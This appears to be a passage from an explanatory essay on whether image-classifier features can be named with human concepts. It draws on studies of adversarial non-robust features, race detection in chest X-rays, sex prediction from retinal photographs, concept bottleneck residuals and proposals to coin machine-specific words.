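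Guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. With random classes, the visible animal or object has almost nothing to do with the label, although the alterations may slightly strengthen visible features of the new class. A separate analysis by Gabriel Goh found that this accounts for a small amount of the accuracy. The fixed rule is a harder test because it consistently pairs the visible animal or object with the wrong label, so a network that learned "deer shapes are ships" would get normal deer wrong. This network was still right more than four times as often as guessing, so it must have learned a good deal from the faint patterns.

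This is strong evidence for the first two premises, but it does not show how much of the normal network's 95.3% accuracy comes from such patterns, since that network could also use visible ones. Ilyas and colleagues also didn't examine individual units or their names.

Later work disputes what the patterns are. Some adversarial examples exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that such cases exist, and their argument requires only that some adversarial examples involve real features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) concludes that a network cannot learn good general representations from non-robust features alone, as it should be able to if they were as useful as ordinary ones. This limits how widely the features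 are useful, but a classifier trained on labels can still rely on them.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) raises the most important objection for naming. It hypothesizes that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive parts of visible things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to patterns that mean nothing to people. The change that makes a classifier label a deer as a cat is invisible, but the feature it triggers might be visible in a photograph of a real cat. If so, a unit for that feature could correctly be named "whiskers". An imperceptible change is therefore weaker evidence of a nameless feature than it seems, and we cannot tell from the altered photographs alone which kind of feature they contain.

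### Recorded race in X-rays

Medical images avoid this ambiguity when experts can't see the property even at its natural strength. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans, which radiologists cannot do. (The study is better known by its 2022 journal version, with Judy Gichoya as first author.) On three large collections of chest X-rays, the networks had AUCs between 0.96 and 0.99 (guessing would give 0.5). The AUC for Black patients stayed at 0.96 or above when the researchers tested each network on the other two collections, so quirks of a single hospital are unlikely to be the main explanation.

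They then tried to find out what the networks were using, in part by predicting race from a suspected cue alone, without the image. If that cue explained how the networks predicted race, the AUC should be high.

| Cue used without the image | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | at most 0.61 |

Another approach was to remove a cue and retrain the classifier. Capping the brightest pixels removes information about bone density, but the AUCs for Black patients were still 0.94 and 0.96. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, the AUC was 0.93 to 0.94.

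Filtering the images did not isolate the signal either. Removing fine detail had little effect until the pictures were obviously blurred. Removing broad shapes left performance high even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray. At a resolution of 4 × 4 pixels, the network still did better than chance. When the researchers divided each X-ray into nine squares and blacked out any one of them, the AUC stayed at 0.90 or 0.91. With only one square visible, it was between 0.60 and 0.88.

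Suppose a unit in a disease classifier carried a signal that people cannot easily see. A radiologist would see nothing unusual in the chest X-rays that activate the unit most, and a heat map might cover most of the picture. The unit would go unnamed or be named after something that a few of the patients happened to share, such as an enlarged heart.

There may also be no single concept to name. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may combine many cues that each predict race only weakly. Even with a perfect vocabulary, the explanation would then be a long list of small contributions that nobody would recognise as race.

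Banerjee and colleagues did not establish whether classifiers trained for other tasks use the information about race in X-rays. They froze a network trained to detect disease and replaced its last layer with one trained to predict race. The new layer predicted race with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86, so the disease network's features contain a lot of information about race, but that information may not affect its disease predictions. The researchers warn that if it did, a radiologist with the same X-rays could not notice that a model was misclassifying Black patients because of their race.

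*Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) tries to determine whether medical image models use information about sex and age or only contain it. One of its methods computes the average feature vector for each sex, then removes the part of every patient's vector that lies along the difference between the two averages. If that difference is (1, 0), a patient's vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The method does the same for patients above and below 60. If disease predictions get worse, the classifier may have used sex or age as a shortcut, or the removed parts may also have carried real signs of disease. The study therefore repeats the comparison on matched patients, among whom sex and age should no longer help predict disease. In one run on glaucoma, the removal lowered performance by 0.019 overall but by only 0.003 in the matched comparison, a drop that could easily be chance. This suggests that the model had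 relied on sex and age, though only a little.

### A hidden feature made partly visible

Neural networks can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists don't learn to do this and can't do it when asked. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.93, and an earlier network trained on nearly 1.8 million images reached 0.97.

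Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to turn this hidden ability into something doctors could learn. They used explanations of the network only as a source of ideas, and tested each idea on eyes the network had never processed:

1. They trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUC was 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another, which they attribute to having only a few thousand images.
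2. They looked at heat maps, and at photographs that a program had altered to look more "male" or more "female" to the network. The "male" versions had extra vessel-like tubes and a more prominent optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. From these observations they wrote down 14 hypotheses.
3. They measured the 14 properties in 100 new photographs. Nine differed between men and women in the expected direction.
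4. They measured those nine again in another 400 photographs, correcting for the number of tests. Five differences remained.

In male eyes, the blood vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker. Four other ideas, including that men have a larger optic disc, passed the third step but failed the fourth. Naming the network's features from the altered pictures alone would have produced several plausible but unconfirmed names.

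Delavari and colleagues then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience with retinal photographs. Participants saw a man's eye next to a woman's and had to pick the man's.

| Group | Before training | After about 15 minutes of training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| Others | 52.0% | 66.2% |

An AUC is also the share of such pairs ranked correctly, so these percentages can be compared with the networks' scores. After training, people did about as well as the small network on its harder test set, but far worse than the best network, which scored 97%.

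The result has two gaps. First, all participants read descriptions of the differences and practised on 50 pairs with feedback, so some may have learned through practice to recognise something nobody had described. The largest confirmed difference, in the number of branching points, has an effect size of 0.30. If the values follow a bell curve, that difference alone would let someone pick the correct eye only about 58% of the time. Second, the study confirms facts about eyes but does not show that the network uses them. Nobody added branches to a photograph, left the rest unchanged and checked whether the network's answer moved towards "male".

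Other researchers began with measurements that eye doctors already use, such as the angles of vessels and the shape of the optic disc. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) reports that combining these measurements predicted sex in young adults with an AUC of 0.779. Women's retinas had higher green and blue intensities and a more oval disc than men's. Delavari and colleagues object that the researchers tested about 40 measurements on one dataset without correcting for the number of tests. A 2026 paper, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still describes the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

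Plain English is enough to describe the part of the signal that people can now see, which is "more branching vessels". Doctors had missed it because it is a small shift in an average, which no single photograph shows. Top-activating images are a poor way to find such a feature, because a viewer would see healthy retinas and probably write "retina" or "blood vessels".

### What viewers bring to the images

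Philosophers of science have discussed the part people play in naming concepts, mainly for methods such as Network Dissection. As Freiesleben reports, López-Rubio (2021) argues that networks can learn natural categories of objects without supervision, but acknowledges that human bias affects judgements of what a unit means. Räz (2023) also points out that a person has to interpret the example images, and that these may share more than one concept. If basketballs are the only orange things in the set, a unit that seems to represent basketballs may instead represent orange things. Räz still finds the evidence that units represent concepts compelling, and recommends using a variety of methods.

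Freiesleben is more sceptical. Viewers tend to find the concepts they already have, so he expects them to overlook any unfamiliar textures in the same pictures. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) add that researchers often judge an explanation by how intuitive it looks, and so fit explanations to people's expectations instead of to the model. They distinguish a *justification*, which is a good reason for a decision, from an *explanation*, which is the actual reason. "It is a cardinal because it has a crest" is a good justification even if the classifier ignored the crest.

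People share concepts partly because they have to talk to each other and handle many different tasks. A classifier is trained without conversation and often on only one task, which a shortcut may solve, so there is reason to expect its features to differ from people's concepts.

People's bias toward seeing themes has limits. In the BotCL study, participants who were shown random regions of random images usually answered "None of them". People seem worse at choosing between themes that are all present, such as a dog, its leash and the lawn. Regions that look alike may also lack a common phrase, as the disagreement between the language-based and vision-based measures of polysemantic units suggests.

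Other researchers think that networks largely learn human concepts. Freiesleben describes Olah and colleagues (2020) as perhaps the strongest proponents of the claim that single units represent concepts. Olah and colleagues also argue that certain tasks require a universal set of concepts. Early units in image classifiers closely resemble edge detectors designed by engineers. Networks trained for one task also adapt well to others, which would be surprising if they had learned only the quirks of one dataset.

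A method called TCAV tests whether a concept affects a classifier's predictions. Researchers collect images with and without the concept, find the direction in the network's activations that best separates them, and check whether moving an image's activations in that direction changes the prediction. Been Kim and colleagues (2018) used TCAV to show that colours such as red affected one classifier's recognition of fire engines.

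Freiesleben accepts that networks learn some human concepts, but he thinks the evidence is limited. Successful transfer shows only that features are general, and people may not share them. For example, the texture of knitted wool could help to recognise sweaters in any dataset, although people mostly go by the shape. TCAV needs example images of a concept, so researchers can use it only to confirm concepts people already have. He speculates that there are "probably many more" useful concepts that people don't use than ones they do.

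Nobody has counted the features that classifiers use and people cannot easily see. The view that classifiers rely on features people can see is compatible, up to a point, with the view that they rely on features people cannot. A classifier could recognise most birds by their crests and wing bars and still use an imperceptible texture to tell two sparrows apart. How much the concept names leave out depends on the network and the task, so researchers have to measure it in each case.

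### Training against fragile features

One remedy is to make the classifier rely less on hard-to-perceive features in the first place. *Robust training* replaces the usual loss L with the worst loss that an allowed change to the image can cause:

average of max over δ of L(x + δ, y)

A feature that an invisible change can reverse now hurts more than it helps, so the classifier learns not to rely on it. Ilyas and colleagues describe this as adding a human preference to training, since people decide which changes should count as small. They think some such preference is unavoidable, because no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as the model relies on non-robust features.

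They also showed that changing the training images can produce the preference. They generated images that preserve only the features a robust classifier uses, and a network trained on them in the ordinary way was considerably resistant to adversarial changes.

Robust training can greatly reduce accuracy, as it did for the ProtoPNet trained on deliberately disturbed images. It also targets fragile features, which are not the same as features that are hard to see. Classifiers could still detect race from X-rays at low resolution and, less accurately, with added noise (AUCs of 0.74 to 0.80). Robust training might therefore keep the signal for race but discard features people can see and name, such as a cat's whiskers.

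### A separate channel for what the concepts miss

Another approach gives the unnamed information its own path to the output, so that its contribution is measurable. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start with a finished network that turns an image x into a feature vector f(x). For each concept, they use 50 pairs of images with and without it to find a direction c in that space. The concept's value is

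⟨f(x), c⟩ / ‖c‖²

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. With f(x) = (3, 4) and c = (2, 0), the value is 6/4 = 1.5. A sparse linear classifier g then predicts the class from the concept values alone.

If that isn't accurate enough, they freeze g and train a second linear classifier r on the full feature vector. The final score is the sum

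g(concept values) + r(f(x))

The second term is called the *residual*. Because g is fixed before r is trained, r mostly learns to correct the concepts' errors. A user can switch the residual off to see how accurate the concepts are on their own.

| Images | Concepts only | Concepts and residual | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.7% | 87.1% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
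| Birds | 58.8% | 61.0% | 61.2% |

The residual adds only 2.2 points of accuracy on the birds, where the 112 concepts come from the dataset itself, but 16 points on CIFAR-100, where the 170 concepts are general. Using 527 concepts on CIFAR-100, with directions taken from CLIP's text vectors, raised the accuracy of the concepts alone to 60.0% and cut the residual's contribution to about 9 points. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the residual mainly changes the prediction when the concepts give a wrong answer, but warn that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

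Rocchi and colleagues describe a variant that feeds the concept values and the full feature vector into one final layer. Training order matters because a layer that learns from both at once can rely on the features alone, even where the concepts would have been enough.

A residual also does little to help users correct the model. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tested it on tasks where corrections to simple post-hoc bottlenecks had worked poorly. The residual improved predictions slightly but did not make corrections more effective. This is expected because changing a concept value does not change r(f(x)).

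The measured share is probably too low, since concept values can also carry information that the concepts' names don't describe. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier result that random words can classify birds. If a network's feature vectors vary in only m independent directions, m random units are generally enough to recover them exactly, however many numbers each vector has. A network with 1,024 features that vary in 50 directions would need 50 random units, far fewer than the 170 concepts used for CIFAR-100. A small residual may therefore mean that the named concepts account for the decision, or just that there are many of them. Replacing the concepts with random units and measuring the residual again would help to tell which.

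Schmalwasser and colleagues also identify two ways a concept's direction can be wrong even without leakage. First, the example images may look different from the task's images, so that a direction learned from zebras and striped shirts fails on striped fish. To estimate this risk, they train a simple classifier to tell the two sets of images apart, and the easier this is, the less they trust the direction. Second, a vision-language model used to label the images may make consistent mistakes, such as always reporting "sky" and "clouds" together. These mistakes become part of the concept, whereas random ones tend to cancel out over many images.

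### No name, or a new one

Some designers leave units unnamed and show only image crops, as UCBM does. This avoids false names, but viewers will usually supply a name themselves, and the crops don't help with a feature they can't see.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words for concepts that machines have and people lack. They think new labels also reduce confirmation bias. A researcher who finds a unit that tracks the mood of a text and calls it "sentiment" will assume it matches the human concept. Calling it "sentiment-M", with M for machine, reminds the researcher that the two probably differ in unknown ways. A concept in a bird classifier could similarly be labelled "crest-M".

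Hewitt and colleagues use chess to show that people can learn concepts they cannot easily see. Schut and colleagues had earlier extracted strategies from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues stress that a new word for such a concept has to refer to something just beyond what its users already understand. The word should also be general enough to be used often, yet specific enough to be informative.

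Their own experiments involve only language models. They add a word to a model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. One word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, the model nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. With the new word in the request, its guesses varied much more, and it needed far fewer to hit the target. Another word stood for the model's own standard for a good answer. The model gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested as "extremely good" in this sense, and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not good".

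These words helped people control a model, which is some evidence that a word can convey a concept between people and models, but this falls far short of explaining a unit in an image classifier. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that referring to a concept is not the same as understanding it. They also discuss the objection that existing words are enough because a longer description can express anything. They reply that long descriptions are hard to use and combine, as we would find if we had no word for "house". For the retinal photographs, the objection seems right so far, since ordinary phrases described all five confirmed differences. For race in X-rays, a new word would currently label something nobody can identify.

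A new word for a visual unit would therefore need a test. People who have seen examples should pick out new images that activate the unit, including ones that activate it weakly, more accurately than people who know only the closest existing word.

### Changing the image and watching the response

Controlled changes to an image can show which features a classifier uses, even if no one has named those features beforehand. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes StylEx, a system in which an image generator learns to vary separate attributes that influence a medical classifier. The generator produces versions of the same image with more or less of each attribute. The researchers applied StylEx to photographs of the outside of the eye, retinal photographs and chest X-rays.

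A panel that included technical, medical and social experts then discussed what each attribute might be. The panel needed this range because an attribute that predicts a disease may reflect biology, the way a clinic takes its pictures or the patients' circumstances. The researchers report that the panel found associations that technical or clinical experts alone would probably have missed. Exaggerating an attribute can reveal a difference too faint to see in unaltered photographs.

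The panel still has to put the attribute into words, and may pick the most familiar part of what changed. The retinal study suggests a way to check the name they choose. Researchers could define it as a measurable property, test that property on new images, then change only that property and see whether the classifier responds. Delavari and colleagues did the first two steps. The third is hard when several properties change together, as the length of blood vessels and the number of their branches usually do.

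The method also needs a change to the image that isolates the feature. Banerjee and colleagues filtered, cropped, blurred and darkened their X-rays, and the networks could still predict race after most of these changes. They ruled out many explanations this way but did not find one that accounted for the predictions.
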